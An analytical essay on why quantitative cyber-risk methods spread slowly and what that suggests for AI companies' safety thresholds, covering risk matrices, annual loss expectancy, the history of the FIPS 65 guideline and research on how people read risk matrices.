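# What the slow uptake of quantitative cyber risk methods predicts for AI companies' risk management

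## Risk matrices, loss estimates and AI safety thresholds

Computer security risk combines the chance that an attack, error or breakdown will harm an organisation through its computers with the size of that harm. Organisations mainly describe it in two ways. They put each risk in a category such as high, medium or low, usually with a colour, or they estimate its probability and the financial loss. The US National Bureau of Standards recommended the second method to federal computer managers as early as 1974, in its *Guidelines for Automatic Data Processing Physical Security and Risk Management*.

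Categorical ratings nevertheless remain common. The FAIR Institute's *2025 State of Cyber Risk Management* (2025) reports a survey of 402 risk professionals, of whom 31% said their organisation took a mainly quantitative approach. Nearly 70% of organisations did not express risk in money. The survey excluded anyone whose employer had no cyber risk programme, so the share of all firms that quantify risk is probably smaller. *Operationalising Information Security Management* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which staff at a financial-technology company value assets on a five-point scale and judge likelihood by expert opinion.

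AI companies face a similar choice. Their safety policies set limits beyond which a model needs stronger safeguards. Most of those limits describe what a model can do and don't give a probability of harm. Some researchers want limits stated as probabilities. Computer security is relevant to whether AI companies will adopt them, because firms in that field have had the option of quantifying risk for half a century.

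### One risk in two formats

Take an imaginary hospital group that worries about ransomware, an attack in which criminals scramble an organisation's files and demand payment for the key.

A risk matrix, also called a heat map, is a grid that rates each risk by categories of likelihood and impact, usually coloured green, yellow and red. On a five-by-five matrix, likelihood might run from 1 (rare) to 5 (almost certain) and impact from 1 (negligible) to 5 (severe). The hospital's security team agrees that an attack is "possible" (3) and that its impact would be "major" (4). The team multiplies the two scores to get 12, which is yellow on this hospital's grid, and lists the attack with the other yellow risks.

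To estimate losses, the team looks at attacks on similar hospitals and judges that its own hospital has roughly a 10% chance of being attacked in any given year. Most attacks would end quickly, but a few would close operating theatres for weeks and bring lawsuits.

| Cost of the attack | Share of attacks | Chance per year | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 60% | 6% | $60,000 |
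| $5 million | 30% | 3% | $150,000 |
| $30 million | 10% | 1% | $300,000 |

The last column adds up to $510,000, which is the annual loss expectancy (ALE). ALE is the expected loss per year from a risk, calculated by multiplying the number of times the event happens per year by its average cost. Here an attack happens 0.1 times a year and costs $5.1 million on average.

The National Bureau of Standards estimated losses from power failures the same way. It considered delays of one hour, four hours, eight hours and a day, with yearly probabilities of 0.75, 0.31, 0.10 and 0.09 and losses from $3,000 to $260,000, and calculated an expected loss of $38,860 a year. It also said that a safeguard should cost less per year than the expected loss it removes. If a backup system cost the hospital $150,000 a year and halved the cost of every attack, it would reduce the hospital's expected loss by $255,000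 a year, so the hospital should buy it. On the matrix, the same purchase might move the impact from "major" to "moderate" and the score from 12 to 9, and the square could well stay yellow.

The matrix gives a rough order of priority, takes only an afternoon, and is easy to follow for people who would never read a table of probabilities. *AssessITS* (2024), which summarises US government guidance on risk assessment, counts ease of communication as the advantage of ranks over numbers. But the matrix leaves out the 1% chance of losing $30 million, which accounts for more than half the expected loss. It also doesn't show how wide its categories are. If "possible" covers anything from 5% to 30% a year and "major" anything from $1 million to $10 million, two risks in the same square can have expected losses of $50,000 and $3 million.

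A single ALE figure does not distinguish frequent small losses from rare large ones. A loss of $510,000 every year and a loss of $51 million once a century have the same ALE, but only the second might close the hospital. This is a reason to keep the whole table and not just its total. The ALE is also less certain than an exact figure implies. If attacks could happen anywhere from once every twenty years to once every five, the ALE could be anywhere from $255,000 to $1.02 million.

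The bureau knew this and wrote, "Clearly this is not an exact science." In its own example, the expected loss from fraud by programmers fell from $155,000 a year to $20,000 after a second look at the assumptions. The bureau still defended the exercise, arguing that disciplined thinking about risk was worth the effort even when the estimate stayed rough.

### Why a score of 12 is not a quantity

The matrix categories form an ordinal scale. Such a scale, for example low, medium and high, puts values in order but doesn't give the distances between them, so the values cannot properly be added or multiplied. Similarly, a runner's second place in a race doesn't show whether they lost by a second or an hour.

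The trouble with multiplying such values is easy to reproduce. Let risk A have likelihood 3 and impact 4, and risk B likelihood 5 and impact 2. A scores 12 and B scores 10, so A comes first. But the labels 1 to 5 were only ever names for an order, and 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 would express the same order of likelihood equally well. With those labels A scores 4 × 4 = 16 and B scores 16 × 2 = 32, and B comes first. Nothing about either risk has changed. (Risk analysts have since proved more general results against matrices.)

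A grid is not harmful in itself. The National Bureau of Standards' *Guideline for Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis* (1979) also used one, with eight levels of cost from $10 to $100 million and eight frequencies from once in 300 years to 100 times a day. Each step was about ten times the one before, and the cells gave losses in dollars per year. For example, a $100,000 loss once in three years came to roughly $30,000 a year. Because the steps had a known size, it made sense to multiply cost by frequency. The bureau thought estimates to the nearest factor of ten were good enough for most purposes.

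Semi-quantitative scales are a middle way between colours and exact figures. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines them as scales made up of ranges of numbers, such as a likelihood of 1–5%. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), formal standards recognise qualitative, semi-quantitative and quantitative measures, depending on context and purpose, so a firm that uses only colours is not obviously in breach of them.

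Readers can also check numerical probabilities for calibration, which is how closely they match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of a hundred events, about ten of them should occur. Nobody can run that check on "possible" unless the word is given a probability range.

The check needs many forecasts, though, and one hospital has too few. It would go ten years without an attack about 35% of the time if the true yearly chance were 10%, and about 60% of the time if it were 5%, so a decade without an attack does little to show which figure is right. Pooling the experience of several hundred hospitals would help a lot. But for an event with a yearly chance of one in a thousand, even a pool of a hundred hospitals would average only one case every ten years.

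### Two kinds of limit for AI models

AI companies set out their risk thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies on how they assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. These risks typically include help with biological weapons and attacks on computer networks. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found twelve published frameworks to assess.

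*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the core structure of a framework as nested if-then commitments. If tests show that a model's abilities have crossed a threshold, the company applies safeguards it named in advance, such as restricting the model to verified users.

Either a capability threshold or a risk threshold can follow the "if". A capability threshold is a limit stated as something a model can do, such as "can help a novice make a weapon", and crossing it triggers safeguards or a decision. A risk threshold is a limit on how likely a harm of a given size may be, such as "raises the yearly chance of harm X by no more than Y". Aviation has used risk thresholds for decades. Koessler and colleagues report that, under US rules, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of at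 most one in a billion per flight-hour.

Capability thresholds have become the most common type in AI safety frameworks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). The forum, an industry body, says this is because capabilities are easier to measure. Aviation regulators can draw on failure data and a good understanding of how aircraft fail, but AI has little such history and may fail in new ways.

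A model that crosses a capability threshold can add very different amounts of risk depending on how many groups try to misuse it. Suppose, using invented figures, that twenty groups a year try to make a certain weapon, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and that a model doubles this chance. The doubling is the model's uplift, meaning how much it raises an attacker's chance of success, or the harm done, compared with having no such model. The yearly probability of at least one success rises from about 2% to about 4%. If only two groups try, it rises from 0.2% to 0.4%. The model crosses the same capability threshold in both cases but adds ten times as much risk in the first. Applying a risk threshold therefore requires estimates of how many groups there are and how capable they are, which tests of the model can't provide.

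A capability threshold resembles a yellow square on a risk matrix in that a company can act on it without estimating a likelihood. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies seemed to consider mainly whether a model could cause large-scale harm and much less how likely that was. But a threshold can be easier to check than a matrix rating, because two laboratories can give a model the same test and compare results, while no test will settle whether a ransomware attack is "possible". Vague wording weakens this advantage, and Stelling and colleagues found thresholds that relied on terms like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. No company reached 25% of the available score for defining how much risk it would tolerate. The scoring criteria came partly from nuclear power and aviation, so the scores measure how far companies are from those industries, not how dangerous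 their models are.

Koessler and colleagues advise companies to combine the two kinds of limit by defining risk thresholds, using them to help set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes common numerical limits, based on expected harm, for the misuse of AI models, but it gives no figure for biological weapons because the evidence is too limited.

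### Producing a number, reporting it, obeying it

Whether companies "take up" probabilities depends on which of three practices one counts. An organisation may produce a number, as when an analyst at the hospital calculates the $510,000 and leaves it in a spreadsheet. It may report the number to its board, a regulator or the public. Or it may commit to acting on the number. If hospital policy requires a new safeguard for any risk above $400,000 a year, managers must buy one even though they might have preferred to wait. For an AI company, the equivalents are estimating the chance that a model contributes to a disaster, publishing the estimate, and holding the model back because the estimate is too high.

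Surveys capture production best, but even those results depend heavily on wording. In PwC's *AI emerges as the top cybersecurity investment priority for companies* (2025), a release on the consulting firm's survey of 3,887 executives, half said they used quantification to measure the financial impact of cyber risk "to a significant or large extent", up from 44% a year earlier. That is well above the FAIR Institute's 31%, and is a reason to be cautious about claiming that nearly everybody still uses colour-coded ratings. Yet PwC's *2025 Global Digital Trust Insights*, apparently the source of the 44%, put only 15% of executives in the group that measured financial impact "to a significant extent". The 44% and 15% figures probably differ because PwC combined different answers.

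Much less is known about how risk estimates affect decisions. In the FAIR Institute's 2025 survey, 99% of respondents said that their organisation had defined how much cyber risk it would accept, and 90% said that the board had formally approved this. Only 45% said that the board used cyber risk information. The FAIR Institute's *2026 State of Cyber Risk Management Report* (2026) puts board use at 63%. This may be real progress, but the institute promotes its own quantitative method and surveys people who already run risk programmes. Boards that use risk information may also decide against what it suggests.

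Koessler and colleagues see this gap as an argument for thresholds, since a limit fixed in advance makes it harder to produce an estimate and then ignore it. They also recognize that once a high estimate can stop a release, the company has a reason to produce a low one. Although they advocate using probabilities, for now they want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them, partly because of this incentive and partly because the estimates are so unreliable.

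### What a historical record can predict

A resemblance between computer security and AI is a weak basis for a forecast. The security record is more useful if it suggests the conditions under which people adopt quantitative methods. Several conditions could explain the slow uptake in security. Firms have had few records of losses, attackers change their methods, often no authority has required a numerical estimate, and many managers may have seen no use for one. These conditions tend to occur together, so we cannot tell from the security record alone which of them mattered.

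Explaining why security managers have been reluctant to adopt quantitative methods requires a comparison with a field where adoption succeeded. If regulators in that field began using probabilities when serious accidents were still too rare to estimate their frequency from past records, then scarce data alone cannot explain the managers' reluctance. The next step would be to identify what the regulators had that the managers lacked, and then check whether AI companies have it.

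The security cases are the 1979 National Bureau of Standards guideline, the risk matrix, the FAIR model, the scoring of software flaws, and cyber insurance. The US government withdrew the guideline in 1995. FAIR splits cyber risk into how often losses occur and how large they are. Nuclear safety is the field that did adopt probabilities. The AI cases are the companies' own frameworks, the laws that now refer to them, and the first attempts to estimate how likely a model is to cause serious harm.

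## The US government's annual loss standard, 1979 to 1995

In July 1978 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises US federal agencies for the president, told every agency to analyse the risks to each of its computer installations. OMB's *Security of Federal Automated Information Systems* (1978) required an analysis before an agency approved the design of a new installation, after any significant change to an existing one, and otherwise at least every five years. OMB wanted agencies to find where they were most vulnerable and use their security resources where they would prevent the most loss. It also made the Department of Commerce responsible for computer security guidelines, and in August 1979 the department's National Bureau of Standards published its guideline on risk analysis, FIPS PUB 65 (FIPS 65).

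The bureau adapted the procedure from the work of Robert Courtney, an engineer at IBM. According to Boise State University's *Module 1*, a textbook chapter on the field's history, Courtney belonged to a working group on measurement at a 1972 workshop that the bureau co-sponsored. The group proposed estimating the probability and cost of six risks: the accidental and deliberate destruction, disclosure and modification of data. Two researchers at the RAND Corporation also wrote formal equations for security risk, but these were of little use because nobody had the data they required. Courtney's approach needed less data because it relied on rough estimates by people who knew the system.

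FIPS 65 appeared in a series of federal standards but was only a guideline. Agencies had to analyse their risks, but they could use another method. The National Bureau of Standards thought a compulsory method would hold back a technique "still in the evolutionary phase", and hoped to set out the essential elements in a later standard.

### How an agency estimated its losses

An agency began by appointing a team from the departments that ran the computers, audited them, guarded the building and used the data. The team listed what everything would cost to replace, which safeguards the site already had, and which threats it realistically faced. Tornadoes, for example, were much more relevant in Kansas than on the coast.

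No team could think of every harmful event, so the bureau told teams to work through the site's data files, or the applications that used them, one at a time. For each one, the team asked what would happen if the data were lost, altered or disclosed, or if the computers stopped working for a few hours or days. It then chose the nearest cost and frequency from two scales:

| Index | Cost of the event (i) | Frequency of the event (f) |
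|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | Once in 300 years |
| 2 | $100 | Once in 30 years |
| 3 | $1,000 | Once in 3 years |
| 4 | $10,000 | Once in 100 days |
| 5 | $100,000 | Once in 10 days |
| 6 | $1 million | Once a day |
| 7 | $10 million | 10 times a day |
| 8 | $100 million | 100 times a day |

A cost index of i stands for 10^i dollars, and a frequency index of f stands for roughly 10^(f − 3) / 3 events a year. Multiplying the two gives the annual loss expectancy:

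ALE = 10^(f + i − 3) / 3

Suppose a fire would cost $100,000 (i = 5) and might happen once in 30 years (f = 2). The exponent is 2 + 5 − 3 = 4, so the ALE is 10,000 / 3, or about $3,300 a year. Teams could instead look up the answer in a table, where the bureau rounded this figure to $3,000.

Choosing the nearest step could misstate the cost and the frequency by a factor of about three each, and their product by a factor of up to ten. The bureau accepted this imprecision. *Automatic Data Processing Risk Assessment* (Reed, 1977), an interim version of the guideline, had called precise estimates "neither necessary nor desirable" because they took time and the team could still refine the few figures that affected its choice of safeguards.

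When an event had never happened, teams had to estimate its frequency from the circumstances. The bureau's example was a payment system in which an employee could redirect a cheque to another address with little risk of detection. If 100 to 1,000 people knew this, fraud was surely more frequent than once in 30 years and probably less frequent than once in ten days. The team would then choose once in three years if 100 or 200 people knew, and once in 100 days if nearly 1,000 did or if managers tolerated petty dishonesty. If each fraud cost $10,000, the ALE would be about $3,000 in the first case and $30,000 in the second, so a judgement about office culture could change the result tenfold.

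To choose safeguards, the team estimated how much each possible measure would reduce the loss from each threat. In the bureau's example, measure A cost $10,000 a year and saved $24,000 on top of its cost, while measure B cost $17,000 and saved $25,000. The two measures prevented some of the same losses, so adding A to B saved only another $6,000.

The analysis sometimes revealed problems that could have been found with little calculation. In the bureau's hypothetical agency, one application kept budget plans online all day although staff seldom used them. Loading the files only on request would remove an exposure of several million dollars for the cost of reviewing the system's requirements.

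The bureau called the review of each file "a tedious business", warned that it could not be hurried, and said that it mainly required highly skilled staff. It suggested that team members meet for only half of each day because their own departments would need them. Reed cited an industry estimate that a team could consider about 2,000 data files a month at best. The imaginary agency had 50,000 reels of tape, so at one file per reel a complete analysis would have taken more than two years. The bureau expected agencies with many files to start with whole applications rather than individual files.

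### The Navy's comparison of five methods

Within a year, a contractor's report for the US Navy compared FIPS 65 with four alternatives. *A Comparison of Risk Assessment Methodologies* (Morse, 1980) gave the top rank to a method that Morse's employer, the System Development Corporation, had produced for the Navy. The ranking therefore deserves little weight. The report's criticisms of FIPS 65 are more useful because anyone can check them against the guideline.

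On accuracy, Morse found that FIPS 65 offered teams advice and encouragement but no specific instructions for estimating a frequency or a cost. It also required many estimates, because a team had to judge a threat's frequency separately for each of four kinds of harm to every asset the threat could affect. With 50 applications and ten threats to each, a team would have to estimate 2,000 frequencies and 2,000 costs. Under the Air Force's method, staff estimated each threat's frequency once and reused it, so a first pass would need only ten frequencies.

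The guideline was vague about manpower, but Morse expected that a group of experts would need "a considerable period of time" to get good results. Morse estimated that the Air Force's method, which had a 60-day schedule, would take four to six person-months, whereas one knowledgeable person could apply a published checklist of 954 security questions in about a week. The checklist produced no loss figure to support a budget request, but Morse wondered whether risk analysis would pass its own cost-benefit test and thought the checklist might well be better value.

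A method was reliable if two equally expert teams would reach similar figures for the same site. Morse expected teams using FIPS 65 to differ more than teams using the Air Force or Navy methods, because the guideline left so much to the discretion of its users. Morse inferred this from the instructions and did not test it on real teams, but the cheque example shows how easily two teams could differ.

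The Navy's method already relied partly on words. Users rated vulnerabilities from very low to very high, and they did not have to put a dollar value on assets such as classified data. The Air Force had adopted a numerical risk threshold. Staff did not have to consider new safeguards if a site's expected yearly loss was below 10% of the value of its assets. Morse found no justification for the 10%, and noted that staff had a strong incentive to come in under it because choosing safeguards was so laborious. Koessler and colleagues worry about a similar incentive at AI companies.

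### Withdrawal and replacement

Agencies also differed substantially in how they interpreted OMB's 1978 memorandum, according to a task team that evaluated their security plans. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported this finding in a 1980 summary, *Central Agencies' Compliance With OMB Circular A-71, Transmittal Memorandum No. 1*. Two years later, in *Federal Information Systems Remain Highly Vulnerable*, GAO called on OMB to clarify its guidance and supervise agencies more closely. FIPS 65 therefore never had a strict regulator, which makes it harder to blame the method alone for what followed.

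OMB proposed to end the requirement for formal risk analyses in April 1995. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as the bureau was by then called, withdrew FIPS 65 on August 25, 1995, according to NIST's *Archived Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS) Publications* (2009). OMB made its own change final the following February. OMB's *Management of Federal Information Resources* (1996) explained that agencies had spent substantial resources on complex analyses "with limited tangible benefit in terms of improved security", and said they should instead assess risks in general terms and act on them. OMB did not argue that the loss estimates had been wrong.

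OMB received 32 comments on its proposal, and several warned that without formal analyses it would be hard to convince senior managers that they needed security. Several others welcomed the change because they did not think the analyses were worth the cost.

Computing had also changed since 1978, when OMB wrote its rules for central computers that mostly ran custom-built software. By 1996 nearly every federal employee had access to government systems, many of which ran off-the-shelf software and connected to outside networks. Tracing each file through such a system, as FIPS 65 required, would have been far more work than tracing files in a single computer room.

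NIST lists its Special Publication 800-30 as the replacement for FIPS 65, but did not publish it until 2002. Under that guide, agencies rated likelihood and impact as high, medium or low and combined the two ratings in a matrix. The bureau's 1974 guideline outlasted FIPS 65 and remained in effect until February 2005.

Current guidance allows agencies to calculate an ALE but does not encourage them to. Boise State University describes the later SP 800-30 as letting organisations use one method or several, depending on their needs and data. *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026) says that frameworks from NIST and the International Organization for Standardization prescribe no single probabilistic method for estimating the frequency or size of losses.

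### Was the risk measurable at all?

In *How Much Is Enough?*, written at Stanford University in 2000, Kevin Soo Hoo divided the history of these methods into two generations. Soo Hoo argued that the first generation of risk modellers treated systems as either secure or insecure and got stuck in endless assessment and disagreement. Their successors turned to non-numerical methods, which they had designed partly to be acceptable to organisations.

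Morse's findings make this account plausible, since a team that has to produce thousands of estimates with little guidance could argue about any of them. OMB's complaint about cost also fits this account. Verbal ratings probably caused fewer arguments because they concealed disagreement. A manager who expects an attack every five years and one who expects it every fifty can both call it "possible".

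Soo Hoo expected the second generation to be temporary, with insurance, legal liability and competition bringing back quantitative methods. That has only partly happened. The FAIR model, a successor to ALE, has gained a following, but most organisations in the FAIR Institute's 2025 survey still did not express cyber risk in monetary terms.

Donn Parker, a veteran researcher on computer crime, thought the whole project was mistaken because nobody can measure the risk of a rare, deliberate attack. Its frequency depends on enemies whose skills, motives and targets the defender does not know. When a defender closes one weakness, attackers often look for another, so reducing one risk may increase a different one. The size of the loss is no easier to predict. Barings Bank, for example, collapsed because one branch, in Singapore, had not divided a few duties between different people. Victims also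 keep their losses confidential, which leaves too few records to learn from.

Parker made an exception for frequent incidents such as virus infections, where a firm can calculate the return on a safeguard from its own experience. For rare attacks, Parker recommended diligence, which meant obeying the law, following standards and doing better than similar organisations. Managers can check this, but it doesn't tell them whether those other organisations are doing enough. Rich (2010), in *FireStarter*, made a similar distinction for a different reason, and considered ALE useful for lost laptops but worthless for most information security because nobody can measure the value of information.

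The security writer Bruce Schneier took the opposite view in *Does Risk Management Make Sense?* (2008). He conceded that firms often lack the data and that the risks keep changing, but thought they should try anyway, since they would otherwise rely on emotions, hunches and anecdotes.

A rough range can also be enough for a decision. Suppose a safeguard costs $10,000 a year and a team estimates that it would prevent losses of between $30,000 and $300,000 a year. The agency should buy it, even without a more precise estimate. If the range is $3,000 to $30,000, the agency needs a better estimate or a cheaper safeguard. In a shorter paper, also called *How Much Is Enough?*, Soo Hoo argued that expressing uncertainty as a probability distribution could reduce or even prevent disputes over poor data.

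This answers Parker only in part. If attackers move to another weakness, the safeguard may prevent much less than the team assumed, and a range wide enough to allow for that will often include the safeguard's cost. A range can also be wrong if the data behind it are biased. Soo Hoo tried the approach on publicly available data and found that only the cheapest additional safeguards were worth buying, but called this conclusion "very weak" because many security experts believed the data understated the extent and cost of computer crime.

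## What proofs and experiments show about risk matrices

When NIST replaced FIPS 65 with a guide that used a matrix, federal agencies got a method that took much less work but did not necessarily rank risks correctly. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2008) observed that national and international standards had led many organisations to adopt matrices, although little research had checked whether they improved decisions. Cox assumed that every risk has a true probability and a true severity, and analysed mathematically how closely a coloured grid can agree with them.

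### Three conditions on the colours

Cox puts severity on the horizontal axis and probability on the vertical axis, both from 0 to 1, and defines the size of a risk as their product. A risk with a probability of 0.5 and a severity of 0.4 has a size of 0.2. A reader of the matrix sees only which square the risk is in.

*Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a post on the project management blog Eight to Late, explains the three conditions that Cox put on a sensible matrix. Under weak consistency, every risk in a red square must be larger than every risk in a green one. Under betweenness, a risk whose probability and severity both rise must pass through an intermediate colour on its way from green to red. Under consistent colouring, risks of equal size should have the same colour. No grid can fully meet this condition, so Cox applied it only to red and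 green and allowed exceptions for yellow.

A severity of 0.4 and a probability of 0.5 give a risk of size 0.2, and so do a severity of 0.8 and a probability of 0.25. All the combinations that give 0.2 lie on a curve that slopes down from left to right, which the horizontal and vertical edges of the squares can't follow. If a red square is directly to the right of a green one, the equal-risk curve through the middle of their shared edge has part of the green square above it and part of the red square below it, so some green risks are larger than some red ones. Red and green squares therefore can't share an edge if every red risk is to be larger than every green one.

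The bottom row cannot contain a red square either. It includes events with a probability close to zero, whose size is also close to zero however severe they are, so they are smaller than some of the risks in the green corner. The same argument applies to the left-hand column.

With all three conditions in place, the whole left column and bottom row must be green, and the next column and row can't contain any red. This leaves only one way to colour a three-by-three or four-by-four matrix in three colours. The four-by-four version looks like this:

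| Probability | Severity 0–0.25 | Severity 0.25–0.5 | Severity 0.5–0.75 | Severity 0.75–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75–1 | green | yellow | red | red |
| 0.5–0.75 | green | yellow | red | red |
| 0.25–0.5 | green | yellow | yellow | yellow |
| 0–0.25 | green | green | green | green |

Only the top right square is red on a three-by-three matrix. A five-by-five matrix has two possible colourings, according to *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021).

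Many managers would object to the bottom row, where the worst possible event is green as long as its probability is below 0.25. The US military standard MIL-STD-882C, which Krisper reproduces, rates an "improbable" catastrophe as medium and a "remote" one as high. This can be reasonable, because a hospital that could survive many small losses but not one enormous one has good reason to worry about the enormous one beyond its expected cost. But then the colours express the hospital's priorities as well as the size of the risk, and Cox's conditions no longer describe what the hospital wants. The rule about the bottom row also assumes that the lowest category reaches down to zero. If the category runs from, say, once in 300 years to once in 30, the argument for that rule fails, although red and green squares still can't share an edge.

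### How many risks the colours can separate

Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, which Cox put at less than 10%.

The permitted three-by-three colouring, with five green squares, three yellow and one red, does little better. The colours guarantee the right order only when one risk is red and the other is green. If risks are spread evenly over the grid, the chance of drawing such a pair at random is 2 × 1/9 × 5/9, or about 12%. In another 43% of pairs, both risks have the same colour, so the matrix doesn't rank them. In the remaining 44%, one risk is yellow and the other is red or green. The colours usually put these pairs in the right order, but the reader can't tell when the order is wrong. On the four-by-four matrix, the share of pairs with a guaranteed order rises to about 22%.

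Ties matter most when the tied risks differ greatly in size, like the expected losses of $50,000 and $3 million that could share a square on the hospital's matrix. Cox called this problem range compression, and it remains even when the categories are precisely defined. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* suggests categories such as one to ten deaths and a yearly likelihood between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. A square with those limits covers expected deaths from 0.00001 to 0.001 a year, a hundredfold range.

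Wide categories can also reverse the order of two risks. Krisper retells an example from Cox and colleagues in which one fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under MIL-STD-882C, both arguably count as "frequent", the highest frequency category. The small leak has negligible severity and gets a medium rating, while the larger one gets a high rating. Yet the small leak spills 840 times a week, for a total of 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the larger one. Both get the same frequency rating because the top category has no upper limit.

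### Worse than tossing a coin

If one risk is both likelier and more severe than another, a sensibly coloured matrix will never put it in a lower category. Such a matrix can rank two risks in the wrong order only when one is likelier and the other more severe. Cox therefore looked at risks whose probability falls as their severity rises, and found that a matrix could rank them worse than chance.

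Suppose a two-by-two matrix divides the probability and severity scales at 0.5. The low-low square is green, the high-high square is red and the other two are yellow. Suppose also that every risk's probability equals 0.75 minus its severity.

| Risk | Severity | Probability | Size | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | yellow |
| B | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.140 | green |
| C | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | yellow |

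Risk B is more than twice as large as A or C but has the safer colour. In this family, risks with a severity between 0.25 and 0.5 are green, and their sizes run from 0.125 to 0.141. Those with a severity below 0.25 or above 0.5 are yellow, and all of them are smaller than 0.125. The matrix therefore misranks every pair of one green and one yellow risk in the family.

If severities are spread evenly from 0 to 0.75, 44% of random pairs have different colours and the rest are ties. A manager who followed the colours and tossed a coin for the ties would rank about 28% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for tossing a coin every time.

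Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, say that a negative correlation between frequency and severity is to be expected in many uses of risk matrices, and perhaps most. One reason is that organisations have already worked to make the most serious events rare. A negative correlation makes reversals possible but does not guarantee them. In the hospital example, the costliest ransomware attacks were the least likely but still had the largest expected loss.

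Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's warning on twelve infections that patients can catch from donated blood, using Canadian prevalence figures from 1987 to 1996. The severity scores, which ranged from 10 to 100,000, were judgements based on National Health Service criteria. More frequent infections tended to be less severe, with a rank correlation of −0.81 (−1 would mean exactly opposite orders). The matrix showed strong range compression, since the largest green risk was about a thousand times the smallest. But every yellow risk was larger than every green one, so the colours put the real infections in the right order.

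Vatanpour and colleagues produced a reversal only by adding four imaginary infections, based on a curve they had fitted to the data. Two of these were rated yellow, with sizes of 0.21 and 0.5, while a real virus with a size of 3 was rated green. They concluded that the theoretical problem was real but had limited practical scope in this case. Twelve infections are too few to show how often it occurs elsewhere, particularly in computer security, where few organisations have the frequency data to run the same check.

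### Different readings of the same words

Cox's proofs assume that everyone puts each risk in the correct square. In practice, people must first agree on what the categories mean. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) notes that "serious possibility" has meant anything from a 20% to an 80% chance among intelligence analysts. Words such as "unlikely" can hide similar disagreement, including when people use them to rate risks from AI models.

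Definitions help only if they leave no gaps. The automotive safety standard ISO 26262 has one exposure category for situations that most drivers encounter a few times a year and another for those that an average driver encounters at least once a month. Krisper asks where the border between them lies, and whether "most drivers" means 51% or 99%. Lowering a borderline score by one step can halve the effort needed to develop a product, so engineers have a reason to prefer the lower score, much as Air Force staff had reason to keep their loss estimates below the 10% limit.

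A numerical range for each word would settle where the border lies, but according to Krisper, people misinterpret even exactly defined probabilities. Many people also don't think about risk numerically. Freeman (2020), in *The strange world of risk perception, and communicating risks*, found that members of the public used no numbers when talking to researchers about covid-19.

The form people use to rate risks also affects their ratings. Kutej, Rass and Alexandrowicz (2025), in *Comparing Traditional and Graphical Risk Matrices*, asked healthcare professionals to rate the same scenarios twice, once on an ordinary matrix and once on a graphic that let them show their uncertainty as a range. The two sets of ratings differed systematically, especially for probability, though this doesn't establish which set was more accurate.

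*Problems with scoring methods and ordinal scales in risk assessment* (Hubbard and Evans, 2010) extended the criticism from matrices to all common scoring methods that rely on judgement. These include weighted scores, in which an assessor rates several factors, multiplies each rating by a weight and adds up the results. Adding them up has the same flaw as multiplying likelihood by impact. People's rating habits make the problem worse. Krisper cites research by Hubbard and others in which people avoided the ends of a scale, which can reduce a five-point scale to three points in use. The direction of the numbering can also change the ratings.

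### Two experiments with flood risks

Sutherland and colleagues, based mainly at the University of Cambridge, tested how well people understood risk matrices that others had filled in. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran two online experiments with a total of 2,699 participants, recruited to match the UK population by age and sex.

In the first experiment, 1,426 participants each saw two flood risks, A and B, in one of four formats: a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a "logarithmic" matrix whose cells grew towards the top right, or a short paragraph of text. The likelihood categories came from the UK's National Risk Register and rose roughly fivefold at each step, from less than 0.2% to more than 25%.

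Participants answered eight basic questions, such as which risk was more likely, and did well in every format. They then answered eighteen harder ones, which required comparing risks and remembering that the steps were unequal. For example, they had to say which of two flood defence measures had reduced likelihood more. The average score was 7.60 out of 18 for the standard matrix, 7.20 for the square one, 7.75 for the logarithmic one and 7.21 for the text. Only the logarithmic matrix produced significantly better scores than the text, and the difference was small.

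The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, also varied the labels on the scale. Half saw levels numbered 1 to 5, and the other half saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told everyone that each level was five times the one before. They also varied whether the explanation of the scale appeared in a separate key or within the matrix or text.

| Labels | Explanation | Standard matrix | Logarithmic matrix | Text |
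|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Separate key | 7.60 | 7.40 | 7.23 |
| 1 to 5 | Built in | 7.84 | 8.36 | 7.09 |
| 1 to 625 | Separate key | 10.32 | 10.10 | 10.91 |
| 1 to 625 | Built in | 10.86 | 11.05 | 9.19 |

The labels affected scores far more than the format did. Participants averaged 10.39 with the 1-to-625 labels and 7.61 with the 1-to-5 labels. Some of the gain came from questions about how many times more likely one risk was than another, which the larger numbers made easy, but most of it remained when the researchers left those questions out. Scores were more than three points higher with text, the 1-to-625 labels and a separate key than with the standard matrix and the 1-to-5 labels. The grid still helped somewhat, since both matrices beat text overall when the researchers added the basic questions to the score.

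The usual labels also distort any score calculated from them. If each step on both scales is a fivefold increase, a risk at likelihood level 5 and impact level 1 is five times as large as one at levels 3 and 2, but multiplying the levels gives the larger risk a score of 5 and the smaller one a score of 6.

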